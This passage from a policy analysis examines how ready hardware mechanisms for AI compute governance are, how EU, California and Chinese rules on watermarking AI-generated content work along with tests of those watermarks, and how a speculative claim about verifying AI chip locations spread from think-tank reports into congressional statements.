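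Petrie and Aarne distinguish tamper-evident enclosures, which show marks if somebody opens them and are enough if inspectors visit, from tamper-responsive ones, which permanently disable the chip before an intruder can reach the secrets inside. In the strongest version of FlexHEG, all data entering or leaving the chip would pass through hardware that the guarantee processor controls. Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much this would slow the chip down.

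Some of the parts exist. IBM and Private Machines sell four tamper-responsive devices with the highest rating under the US government's standard for such hardware. These devices protect small cryptographic processors, and Petrie and Aarne say that a version for AI chips would have to fit a different shape and get rid of a lot of heat. They also mention a FlexHEG prototype that takes detailed measurements of a chip's power use. These measurements are useful for cross-checking other evidence, but the prototype is far short of a processor that controls the chip's data inside a sealed box.

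Forecasting AI Futures' *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a commentator's overview from around the start of 2026, reports that FlexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024 and that an early prototype was successfully demonstrated that month. It also reports that no FlexHEG project was active at the time of writing, though two start-ups, Tamper Sec and Earendil, were working on tamper protection. The commentator had consulted someone familiar with the work, but companies could be doing more in private.

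### Proving how a model was trained

A proof-of-training protocol lets an inspector check a developer's account of a training run. The developer regularly saves a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and records which data the model processed between saves. The inspector picks a stretch of the run, repeats it from the copy saved at its start using the recorded data, and checks that the result matches the next copy.

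Ansari traces this method to Jia and colleagues and its regulatory version to Yonadav Shavit. Shavit proposed that chip firmware should record fingerprints of the weights, so that inspectors could sample some chips and compare their records with the developer's account. Repeating part of the run exposes the developer's data and weights, so it would have to be done on a computer cluster that both sides trusted. Shavit left provably secure and efficient protocols to future work, and Ansari found no system that could handle the largest training runs at a reasonable cost.

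Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the problem of exposure because they mathematically prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. But *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI.

Signed logs are closer to practical use. Petrie and Aarne describe work by two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that uses protected areas of existing processors to sign a record of the software and data loaded for training. An auditor can use the record to confirm that a particular program ran, but the developer could still run other programs without logging them. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, Nvidia's version of the underlying technology worked only within a single server, while the largest training runs need many servers.

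### Ansari's ratings of twenty mechanisms

Ansari collected the hardware proposals in papers on compute governance from 2022 to 2026, merged those that overlapped, and compared the resulting twenty mechanisms with the engineering literature. Seven of them monitor the use of compute, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. Ansari rated each on the four-point maturity scale and judged how well it would suit domestic regulation, an agreement between two countries, a multilateral treaty and voluntary action by industry. Some mechanisms appear more than once in the table because an easy version is more mature than a secure one.

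| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud companies' records; recognising AI training where customers cooperate; coarse power monitoring; analysis of trade data | Physical inspection | Refusing cloud access; export controls; licensing of training runs through reports |
| Near-term | Recognising disguised training; customer identity checks; location tracking by software; chip registries | Remote attestation with commercial security features | Outside limits on cluster size; controls on chip factories and their equipment |
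| Requires R&D | On-chip metering | Attestation of workloads; proof of training; FlexHEG; attestation that can resist states | Off-switches in hardware; remote disabling; licensing enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | None | Joint cryptographic control of training by several parties | Networking limits built into chips; political acceptance of remote disabling |

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty, named as on-chip metering, proof of training and enforcement built into hardware, are the least mature. The ratings support a narrower version of this, because Ansari also gives high marks for treaties to physical inspection, power monitoring, chip registries and controls on chip factories, all of which are at least partly deployable or near-term. Governments willing to admit inspectors could therefore start with much of what a treaty needs. The immature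 mechanisms matter most where governments want to limit inspectors' access, or want a chip to stop by itself when its owner breaks the rules.

As Ansari acknowledges, the ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, not a panel's judgment or the result of tests. Companies may be further ahead than they have said, as Nvidia was with its location software.

The survey can also repeat its sources' mistakes. In April 2026 it repeated the 2024 cost estimate for a worldwide location system, although IAPS had since raised that estimate. It also cites an assessment that on-chip mechanisms have no functional prototypes, without mentioning the 2024 FlexHEG demonstration. That prototype was too limited to justify a higher rating, but the omission shows that a survey of papers can miss what engineers have built.

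### How long would development take?

Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread, a total of five and a half to eight years. The estimate comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank.

Aarne and his colleagues were estimating the work needed to secure a general platform for rules on chips, not to build a meter. They considered much of the platform's functionality already widespread and expected protection against tampering to be the main difficulty. They wrote that leading firms could provide that protection with "as little as 18 months" of committed technical effort, or up to four years. That period begins when the firms commit to the work, not when their report was published. CNAS's summary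 adds that development and deployment would take months in the most optimistic case and years in the most likely one. It gives no separate figure for how long the technology would take to spread, so someone reading only the summary could mistake four years for the outer limit.

Readiness also depends on who might try to tamper with the chips. Forecasting AI Futures interprets the full report as estimating that it would take four to eight years to develop chips that are fully tamper-proof against states, not counting the time for them to spread. It adds that the estimate assumed chip companies would lead the work on tamper protection, which they had not yet done.

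Petrie and Aarne later estimated that adding FlexHEG to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a shorter estimate of two to five years for new chips, including the time for them to spread, and one to three years for adding secure processors to existing chips. None of these ranges is based on a completed project, so their overlap is weak evidence that they are right.

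Petrie and Aarne set a goal of having FlexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. They estimated that building the hardware into new chips would meet that date only if manufacturers started at once and worked quickly, so they favoured adding parts to existing machines. No FlexHEG project was active at the start of 2026, so the goal now looks out of reach by either route.

### Treaties and bans that rely on these designs

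Ansari writes that international proposals all depend on mechanisms that do not yet exist at the standard governments would need. But the proposals differ in how heavily they rely on these mechanisms and in how they describe them.

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that the United States and China lead a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, with monitoring from 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, used about four times the 10²⁴ limit. To enforce the ban, governments would move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities.

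Scher and colleagues treat on-chip mechanisms as something for the treaty's members to develop. Better mechanisms would permit more uses of AI chips with fewer inspections, but at first inspectors would have continuous physical access. They describe remote attestation as "in early stages" and point out that owners could decline to update their chips' firmware. They claim that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. That is a bold claim about finding the world's AI chips and restricting research, but they do not assume that unbuilt chip features already work.

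*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a government-backed effort to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most mental work. It calls hardware-enabled mechanisms "possible technologies" and recommends a defence contract with Nvidia to speed up their development, using emergency production powers to prioritise the work. The paper thus treats the mechanisms as a research goal, and the contract would not guarantee a secure chip.

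Al Ramiah and colleagues are less consistent. They propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would let governments halt dangerous training by combining export controls, chip registries and customer checks with caps and licences built into hardware. Their abstract says that "credible mechanisms already exist", which is true of export controls, but it also lists tamper-proof caps on computation among the proposed tools. In the body of the paper, they say that not all the mechanisms are ready for deployment, especially those that modify hardware, and that FlexHEG is "not yet available". Their table of technical mechanisms says that the caps depend on FlexHEG and need several years of research.

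The table lists a research time of "within a year" for offline licensing, and lists the firmware version as easy to introduce but low in resistance to tampering. The short timetable therefore applies to a licence that might restrain a cooperative company, but a pause on dangerous AI would also have to stop developers with the money and motive to break the licence.

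## Were rules on marking AI-generated content written before the technology was ready?

Meters and off-switches for AI chips are still proposals, but the European Union, California and China already require developers to mark AI-generated content. All three laws cover images, audio and video, and the EU and Chinese laws also cover text. Developers could already mark content when these laws passed, and Google was using a text watermark commercially. But text watermarks are still unreliable on short or edited passages, as EU officials acknowledge in their guidance.

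### Labels, metadata and watermarks

A visible label is a statement that AI made something, such as a caption on a picture or a spoken message at the start of a recording. People can notice it without special software, but someone can remove it by cropping the picture or cutting the recording.

Signed metadata is a record stored in a file alongside the content, such as a note that an AI system made it. The developer adds a digital signature so that software can tell whether anyone has altered the record. The record can still be lost. A screenshot is a new file without the original's metadata, and a website may discard metadata when it processes an upload. Text pasted from a chatbot into an email loses any metadata it had.

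A watermark is a faint pattern in the content itself that software can detect but people can't notice. It may be in the pixels of an image, the sound of a recording or the choice of words in a text. Simple copying leaves it in place, so it can outlast metadata. Editing weakens it because changing the content can also change part of the pattern.

The best-documented text watermark is SynthID-Text, which Google has used in its Gemini products since 2024. It affects how a language model picks each token, which is a word or part of a word.

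1. The model calculates how likely each possible next token is and draws several candidates.
2. A secret key, combined with the few tokens that came before, assigns each candidate a number. In the simplest version, the number is 0 or 1.
3. The candidates compete, and the one with the higher number wins.
4. Someone who holds the key can later recalculate the numbers for a passage and average them. Unmarked text averages about one half, and marked text slightly more.

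The method works only where several different words are plausible. If nearly every candidate is the same word, as in a short factual answer, the key has almost no effect on which word the model produces.

### What the three laws require

| Law | Content | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Images, audio, video, text | Developers must mark outputs in a machine-readable format and make them detectable | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
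| California AI Transparency Act | Images, audio, video | Developers of systems with over a million monthly users must embed hidden provenance data and offer a free detection tool | 2 August 2026, moved from 1 January 2026; large platforms from 1 January 2027 |
| China's labelling measures | Images, audio, video, text and virtual scenes | Providers must add visible labels, and hidden labels in file metadata | 1 September 2025 |

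The EU adopted its marking rule in 2024 but published the details only shortly before the rule began to apply. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to compliance, came out on 10 June 2026. It specifies two layers of marking for images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs: signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so text longer than 200 tokens needs only a watermark. About 190 organisations had signed by August, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal guidelines followed on 20 July, 13 days before the deadline. Developers who break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

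A late amendment to the EU rules, in force from 27 July, also gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). California had postponed its own law the year before, which LexBlog attributes to a wish to align with the EU. Neither delay is good evidence that the technology wasn't ready.

China's regulator released its measures in March 2025, together with a mandatory technical standard, and began enforcing them that September. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that DeepSeek, Douyin and other large companies introduced labels and detection tools. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) require a hidden label in the file's metadata, which developers already knew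 how to write. It was less certain that the label would survive. The measures prohibit tampering with it, which may deter people from removing it on purpose but can't prevent it from being lost by accident.

### Tests of text watermarks

Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two models that anyone can download, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They generated answers to 500 prompts with and without the watermark, left them unedited, and set the detector to wrongly flag 1 per cent of the unmarked answers. At 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, it detected 39 per cent of the watermarked passages. At 400 tokens, it detected 59 per cent for one model and 56 per cent for the other.

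Even a 1 per cent false-positive rate matters when marked text is rare. Suppose a website receives 10,000 reviews of 200 tokens each, and 100 of them carry the mark. The detector would find 39 of the marked reviews and wrongly flag 99 unmarked ones.

These figures may understate how well companies can detect their own watermarked text. Nemecek and colleagues used a simple detector rather than the trained one that Google also distributes, and the companies might apply the watermark more strongly than the study did. In September 2026, outsiders could not check this because neither Google nor Anthropic had released matching samples of marked and unmarked text from its own system.

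The detector did barely better than guessing on computer code. This has little bearing on whether developers comply with the AI Act, because the European Commission (2026) places source code outside Article 50(2) in its July guidelines, although Nemecek and colleagues count it as a compliance gap.

Editing makes detection harder. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) simulates a simplified version of SynthID-Text on artificial text. In one setting, each token in a marked passage has about a 59.5 per cent chance of scoring 1, compared with 50 per cent in an unmarked passage. A marked passage of 200 tokens should therefore contain about 119 ones instead of 100. The count varies by chance, so a detector with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate can't flag a passage unless the count exceeds 116.

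Suppose an editor then replaces one token in ten. Each number depends on a token and the four before it, so it keeps its bias only if all five survive:

(1 − 0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.59

The expected excess falls from 19 ones to 11, which is below the threshold, so the detector misses most such passages. It works better on longer passages. In a passage of 3,200 tokens, the same amount of editing leaves an excess of about 180, well above the threshold of 66.

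In the simulation, after one token in ten had changed, the detector confirmed the mark in 24 per cent of marked 200-token passages and 90 per cent of 3,200-token passages. About two-thirds of the short passages were inconclusive. The exact percentages won't carry over to Gemini or Claude, whose text is less regular, but marks should still be easier to detect in longer passages and harder to detect in edited ones.

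Delbianco and colleagues also found that a detector calibrated only on clean text can give confident but wrong results. They applied one to marked passages in which 15 per cent of the tokens had changed. For 80 to 99.8 per cent of these passages, depending on the setting, it wrongly reported that the evidence did not support a watermark.

No developer can promise a mark that survives every change to the text. Anthropic says its watermark withstands light editing but not a complete rewrite, which is consistent with published research on similar schemes. Delbianco and colleagues also cite a 2024 proof by Zhang and colleagues that, under broad assumptions about what an attacker can do, no watermark is certain to survive attacks that preserve the quality of the text.

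### What supporters and critics claimed

Recital 133, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, gives watermarks, metadata, cryptographic proofs of origin, logs and fingerprints as examples of techniques for marking AI-generated content. (A fingerprint is a compact description that lets software recognise content it has seen before.) The recital allows for combinations but does not specify which techniques were mature. Ansari criticises the same omission in writing about chips.

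The experts who drafted the code drew those distinctions two years later. They judged that logs or fingerprints alone were not enough, and that tools for recognising unmarked AI content were not yet mature. For most content, they wrote, "no single marking technique suffices to meet the four requirements" of the Act. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) reports that they had already taken this position in their first draft, in December 2025. Nothing in the recital contradicted it, but a legislator who read only the list could not have known about these limits.

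There were warnings when the Act was new. In 2024 OpenAI explained why it had decided not to release a text watermark it had built. It said, among other reasons, that people could get around the mark, that even a low error rate would produce many false accusations, and that non-native speakers would bear more of the burden. These objections were reasonable, though they came from a company that would have to apply the rule. OpenAI has since signed the code.

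California's legislators knew that feasibility was an open question. The official digest in the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) notes that earlier law had ordered an investigation into the feasibility of provenance standards for state departments. Supporters were less cautious when the Act took effect. The office of Senator Josh Becker, the law's co-author, announced in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* that AI content would "increasingly carry provenance information that remains attached as it is shared online". The word "increasingly" qualifies the claim, but metadata often does not remain attached, and the duties on large platforms, where much of the sharing happens, don't begin until January 2027. The tests on text don't show how well California's marks will last, because the law covers only images, audio and video.

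Critics of watermarking also went beyond the evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that all Claude models released after the EU deadline would watermark their text and that users could not turn this off. Many users objected that this would inevitably make generated code worse. Nemecek and colleagues found that 61.8 per cent of Gemma's watermarked programs worked, compared with 61.4 per cent of its unmarked ones. For Llama the figures were 60.7 and 63.8 per cent, a small but real loss. The watermark made no more difference to prose than running the model a second time. A tool that supposedly removed Claude's watermark collected more than 10,000 endorsements on the software site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

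### "As far as this is technically feasible"

The first sentence of Article 50(2) requires developers, without qualification, to mark their output and make it detectable. The second requires their methods to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. So a developer can't use the imperfection of watermarks as a reason to skip marking, but can argue that a particular level of performance isn't feasible. The Chip Security Act contains similar wording about feasibility.

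In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets "technically feasible" as possible with currently available technology, methods and engineering practices. Developers don't have to use a technique that nobody has finished developing or put on the market. Article 50(2) is therefore not a technology-forcing rule, which would demand more than current technology can do so that industry develops something better. Feasibility is judged separately from cost and by the same test for every company, so a small developer can't call a method infeasible just because it lacks the staff.

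For plain text, this wording is honest about the technology's immaturity. The code states that watermarks may be less reliable on plain text just over 200 tokens long than on very long text. It also allows developers to restrict plain-text detectors to verified experts, such as researchers and journalists, because the results might mislead. This restriction is a sensible precaution against false accusations, but it may leave a reader with no way to check a suspicious message, even though the stated purpose of Article 50(2) is to help people distinguish AI content from other content.

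The code calls for marks with "a high level of reliability" and "low error rates", but it sets no figure for either. A regulator who learned that a detector found 39 per cent of short passages would have no official number to compare it with. Until recognised benchmarks exist, developers test their own systems against their own standards, and national regulators may review the results. Signing the code does not prove compliance. The guidelines explain how the Commission reads the law, but the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

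The definition of "state of the art" adds to the difficulty because it refers to what practitioners accept as good practice. If every large developer used a weak watermark, a weak watermark could become the legal standard. The guidelines require developers to keep up as techniques improve, but someone must first show that a better method works outside the laboratory. Article 50(2) therefore allows for the limits of the technology but leaves the hardest judgment first to developers, then to regulators and courts.

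Interoperability is the clearest case of a requirement written before the technology was ready. Each company uses its own watermark and key, so a person checking whether a passage is AI-generated might have to try every company's detector. When the code was published, standards for working across companies existed only for signed metadata. The drafters acknowledged this gap, and the European Commission gave signatories until 2 February 2027 to introduce a shared detector, a public way to find the right detector, or something equivalent.

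### The case for imperfect marks

A mark can be useful even if some edits remove it. Many people who share AI-generated content have no reason to hide its origin, and the marks on that content can help platforms label it. The Commission also expects the marks to help large platforms assess and limit disinformation, which a separate EU law requires them to do.

Weak evidence from single messages can also add up across an account. If an account posts ten unedited messages of 200 tokens, all from a marked model, a detector that catches 39 per cent of such messages has a 95 per cent chance of flagging at least two. If none of the ten messages carries a mark, a detector with a 1 per cent error rate has about a 0.4 per cent chance of flagging at least two. These figures assume that the errors are independent and that the platform fixed its rule in advance, since testing until something is flagged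 will eventually produce a false alarm.

A carefully designed detector also fails in a fairly harmless way. Delbianco and colleagues proposed one that can return "inconclusive" as a result. It confirmed the watermark in 88 per cent of marked 1,600-token passages when no tokens had been edited, but in only 3 per cent when 40 per cent of tokens had been. Nearly all the rest became inconclusive, and the detector never wrongly attributed the mark to more than 1.7 per cent of unmarked passages. A student whose essay carries no watermark would therefore face little additional risk of a false accusation.

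These benefits depend on people interpreting the result correctly. A watermark shows that a particular model was involved, but the model may only have polished a person's own draft. A missing watermark shows even less, because the content may have come from another model or lost its mark. A 2026 committee analysis for the California Legislature summarised the state's laws as making AI developers disclose that their content is "fake" and camera makers that theirs is "real". Plenty of content will carry neither mark, including old photographs, the output of systems with fewer than a million users, and AI images that have lost their metadata. Anyone who assumes that an image without a "fake" mark is authentic would be fooled by those AI images.

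## How does a speculative proposal come to be cited as fact in lawmaking?

Legislators who hear that a technology exists usually can't tell whether the claim is based on a test or only on a report that quoted an earlier report. In a citation cascade, each document cites the one before it, and the claim gains authority without any new evidence. The claim that officials can verify the location of exported AI chips went through several reports before it reached Congress, and it was stated more confidently along the way. New evidence explains only some of that change.

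### A cascade in medical research

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced the claim that muscle fibres in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce β-amyloid and that this protein, known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, injures the fibres. At least 200 journal articles had presented the claim as likely or established.

Greenberg, a neurologist, searched a medical database for English-language papers that might discuss the claim and read the 766 it returned. He found 242 papers with statements about the claim, linked by 675 citations. He recorded which papers contained original data on the claim and which were reviews or experiments on animals and cells. He also marked each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. A colleague checked 17 per cent of the papers.

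He then counted citation paths, the routes a reader can follow from one paper to another. If paper A cites B and B cites C, the three paths are A to B, B to C, and A to C through B. Paths multiply quickly because each new citation also links the citing paper to everything the cited paper cites. This network had about 220,600 paths.

Later authors mostly cited evidence that supported the claim. Four papers with original data, all from one laboratory, supported it, and six contained data that weakened or refuted it. The four supportive papers received 94 per cent of the citations to original data. Three other laboratories had examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, out of the thousands of fibres in a typical sample. Other researchers left these results out of their papers, although nobody had published a rebuttal.

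Review papers then amplified the claim. About 95 per cent of all citation paths ran through four review papers by one research group, and none of the four contained new data on the question. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, while the number of supportive citation paths grew 777-fold.

Some authors also cited a hypothesis as fact. One paper had suggested that protein deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it as showing that the deposits came before other damage. Greenberg found 37 citations supporting statements about this timing, and nine of them were to papers that contained nothing about it.

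The distortions also appeared in requests for public money. Greenberg obtained nine grant proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded and found one-sided citation or invented support in eight of them.

Greenberg studied why people believed the claim and didn't test whether it was true. A correct claim can spread in the same way. Other researchers have since found similar patterns elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a "frenzy of mutual citation" among surgeons who favoured one lung operation, and *Selective citation in scientific literature* found that studies reporting harm from the chemical bisphenol A were 1.5 times more likely to be cited than studies reporting no harm. Researchers tend to examine fields they already suspect, so these cases don't show how common cascades are.

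### The first reports on chip location

Government interest in chip-based controls came before the main reports. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for proposals for hardware that could limit the training of powerful AI models, and suggested that chips with these features might be exempt from some export restrictions. Two think tanks, CNAS and RAND, published reports on such hardware in January 2024.

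CNAS said in its report that much of the functionality needed for on-chip governance was "already widely deployed", but that existing technologies "need to be hardened" before officials could rely on them against people trying to evade export controls. Both statements were about chip mechanisms in general. RAND's report, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, contributed less to the claim about location. Later CNAS and IAPS papers cite it for other ideas, such as restricting the connections between chips.

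Brass and Aarne's May 2024 paper for IAPS made the first detailed case for checking the location of AI chips. Their main finding was that a software-only method "seems both feasible and relatively cheap" to introduce "in the near future". They based this on analysis and published ping times, not on a test of an AI chip.

Brass and Aarne called the paper an "initial introduction" and said open questions remained before such a system would be viable. Nobody had settled who would run the checks, where the landmark servers would go or exactly how chips would prove their identity. Later writers did have some basis for optimism, because Brass and Aarne were more confident about the narrow task of showing that a chip was outside a restricted country, and thought this capability was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible.

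Two months later, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed "How can the location of AI hardware be verified?" among its research questions. This is consistent with Brass and Aarne, because a design can look feasible while important parts of it are unsolved. But a congressional aide would have gotten very different impressions from the two papers.

### From "near future" to "immediately"

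In December 2024, Tim Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri published *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* with CNAS. They urged policymakers to identify mechanisms that were "implementable immediately" and gave country-level location verification as the example. They cited Brass and Aarne for the method and cost, repeating the estimate of less than $1 million and the words "seems both feasible and relatively cheap", but left out the open questions.

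They cited one piece of supporting evidence, early software Nvidia had released that let an H100 chip prove its identity and state, and wrote that the core function for location checks "could already be available" in it. They also repeated the earlier warning that chip mechanisms needed much stronger protection against well-resourced attackers, and cautioned against rushing mechanisms out without research and testing. But these warnings applied to chip mechanisms in general, and they singled out location checks as the kind that could go ahead at once.

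In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a chapter in a 2025 collection of policy proposals, Burga wrote that location checks could be introduced "with little delay". Under his draft rule, chips with approved security features would qualify for higher export limits, and the location requirement would start 60 days after publication. Burga listed two further resources, his own CNAS paper and Brass and Aarne's, and reported no new test. However, his draft would require chip companies to demonstrate that their mechanisms worked before the government certified them.

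In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* drew on much the same literature and also rated the feasibility of ping-based checks as high, but gave a different timescale of two to four years. The previous work it listed was CNAS's January 2024 report and Brass and Aarne's paper. Some of the difference may reflect the systems' different purposes, since a treaty has to withstand cheating by governments. Neither timetable came from building a system and measuring how long it took.

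The unsigned technical note on location verification, which also followed these reports, called the method "practical, implementable" and said that existing protocols could be adapted "without extensive new development". It added evidence from interviews with seven professors, none of whom endorsed the note, and cited measurements on ordinary computers. It also acknowledged that accuracy in permitted countries still needed testing.

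This part of the chain has six documents: CNAS's two reports, Brass and Aarne's paper, Burga's chapter, the unsigned note and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements*. They contain nine citations to one another on location. By Greenberg's way of counting, these form 17 paths, which could make the claim look well supported. None of the six documents reports a location measurement on an AI chip.

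Their authors also overlap. Aarne co-wrote CNAS's January report and the IAPS paper, Fist co-wrote both CNAS reports, and Burga worked on the December paper during an IAPS fellowship. Such overlap is normal in a small specialist field and no sign of bad faith, but it means that the three documents the unsigned note cites together are not three independent confirmations.

This case only partly resembles Greenberg's. He found that later authors had ignored contrary data. Here, the list of work still to do was left out, and nobody had published a failed location test on AI chips that CNAS or Burga could have omitted.

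### The sponsors' claims in May 2025

The strongest form of the claim appeared in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*, published on 5 May 2025, four days before Senator Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. Representative Bill Foster said the tracking technology was "readily available" and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's chips. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China and later co-sponsored the bill, told Reuters that "the technology to do it already exists".

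Other supporters were more careful. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi called location verification "one creative solution we should explore". Foster, who had designed computer chips as a physicist, said that stopping unlicensed chips from starting up, another of his aims, would be technically harder than checking their location.

Reuters reported that unnamed independent experts agreed with Foster, and that two anonymous sources said Google already tracked the location of AI chips in its own data centres. The Google example was new evidence, and it made the "already exists" claim true for at least one company. But although the task was similar, Google faced no adversary. It was tracking chips under its own control in buildings it ran, whereas a smuggler would have the chip and a reason to hide it.

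The article also quoted Fist, introduced as a former engineer and a director at the Institute for Progress, another think tank. He made a more limited claim than Moolenaar, saying that location checks would give a general, country-level position, which would help officials separate chips that had probably not been smuggled from those worth investigating. The article didn't mention that he had co-written both CNAS reports, so readers could easily have taken him for a separate source.

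### The AI Action Plan and the return to Congress

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which recommended that officials work with industry to "explore" the use of "new and existing location verification features" on advanced AI chips. The word "explore" left open whether the features would work well enough, although "existing" implied that some were already available. The plan gave no test results to support the recommendation.

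Some accounts made the plan sound like a requirement. Defense One (2025) reported that it "imposes tracking requirements for advanced chips". A law firm told clients in its summary, *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025), that the Commerce Department was to identify location features "to impose" on chips.

Supporters of the Act then used the plan to argue for it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Representative Huizenga said the bill "directly supports" the plan's recommendations. Moolenaar said it advanced the plan "by implementing location verification".

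Huizenga's statement fairly describes policy, because the White House did want to pursue location checks, but it is not evidence that the checks work. Two months before the plan came out, Moolenaar had said the technology existed, so the plan could not have been his original reason. By 2026 he could cite the President's support for an idea he had already called proven, and the instruction to "explore" it had become a reason to implement it.

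Advocates outside Congress used similar language. Three weeks before the vote, FDD Action told committee members in *Support H.R. 3447, the Chip Security Act* (2026) that location mechanisms would "ensure reliable verification" of whether somebody had illegally diverted a chip. The group cited news reports on the scale of smuggling but no technical source for the claim that verification would be reliable.

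### Documented and inferred links

Think tank reports have footnotes, so anyone can check their sources. But bills rarely cite papers, and politicians seldom name the source of a technical claim in an interview, so tracing a claim from a report to a bill requires inference.

| Link | How we know of it | What happened to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS's January 2024 report to Brass and Aarne | Documented: they cite it | Added: comparison of methods, analysis of attacks, ping times for ordinary computers |
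| Brass and Aarne to CNAS's December 2024 paper | Documented: it cites and quotes them | Cost estimate kept, open questions lost, Nvidia's identity software highlighted |
| CNAS's December paper to Burga | Documented: he lists it as a resource | No test added; a 60-day start date appears |
| The 2024 reports to the sponsors in May 2025 | Inferred from the dates and Fist's part in the same article | Google's tracking added, but the smuggler is missing |
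| The sponsors to the AI Action Plan | Inferred from the dates alone | No test added; the wording is more cautious |
| The AI Action Plan to the sponsors in March 2026 | Documented: Huizenga and Moolenaar refer to it | No test added; "explore" lost |

The inferred links could be wrong. Foster may have relied on his own knowledge of chips, or on private conversations in which, he says, Nvidia's representatives told him the Act's safeguards were feasible. He told Reuters that "we've gotten enough input" to begin detailed talks with manufacturers about carrying out his proposals, but did not say who had provided it. The White House could also have taken the idea directly from the think tanks.

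Congress had already treated the question as open. According to CNAS, the Senate Appropriations Committee approved a bill in July 2024 directing the Commerce Department to report on whether on-chip mechanisms could feasibly be used for export control. The industry bodies that asked for a feasibility review a year later wanted something similar, though for their own reasons.

### Did better evidence make the claim stronger?

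People may have become more confident because the technology was improving. The dates make this plausible for some links and unlikely for others.

The Nvidia software that CNAS pointed to doesn't explain the change from "near future" in May 2024 to "immediately" in December. The software dates from February 2024, before Brass and Aarne's paper appeared, and they had already noted that the H100's security features could probably support location checks. "Implementable immediately" might have meant only that work could begin at once, but a legislator would more likely take it to mean that the system was ready to use.

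New information partly explains the sponsors' confidence in May 2025. Google's tracking was an example of the technology in use. Mulligan reported on 19 May that Nvidia had recently acknowledged it could develop a system to transmit limited data, including location. In the same article, James Petrie, who had worked on firmware at Intel, thought the necessary update would not take Nvidia much work. This evidence supports the view that engineers could build the system, but it doesn't show that a system for catching smugglers already existed.

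By March 2026 Transformer had reported the H100 demonstration and Reuters had reported Nvidia's own location software. Both would have given the sponsors better grounds than they had in 2025, but Huizenga and Moolenaar mentioned neither in their committee statements and appealed to the AI Action Plan instead. Huizenga also said that the bill had benefited from the administration's "technical assistance", but in Congress that phrase usually means an agency's comments on a bill's drafting, not laboratory tests.

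Specialists with more evidence gave a more cautious timetable. In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald knew about the H100 prototype and Nvidia's work, but they still classed the method as "novel" and among those that would take about a year to implement. Almost two years earlier, CNAS's timetable had been "immediately". If better evidence had driven the claim throughout, the most confident timetable would probably not have come before the first demonstration.

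### How to audit a chain of claims

Greenberg used software to measure which papers had the most influence, but he had to read them closely to find out which ones contained data and whether the citations were accurate. A legislative aide can do a smaller version of this analysis by hand.

1. Write out the claim in full, including the job, the opponent, the scale and the date. "Location verification exists" is too vague to check.
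2. Collect the documents that make the claim and any that dispute it. Record the date, the exact words and the source cited.
3. Follow each citation back to the first source, and read it to see whether it supports those words.
4. Count the independent tests. Two articles about one demonstration describe one test, and a review that describes it adds none.
5. Check whether later documents cite those tests, including any with poor results.
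6. Compare the dates. A test cannot have supported a statement that somebody made before it took place.

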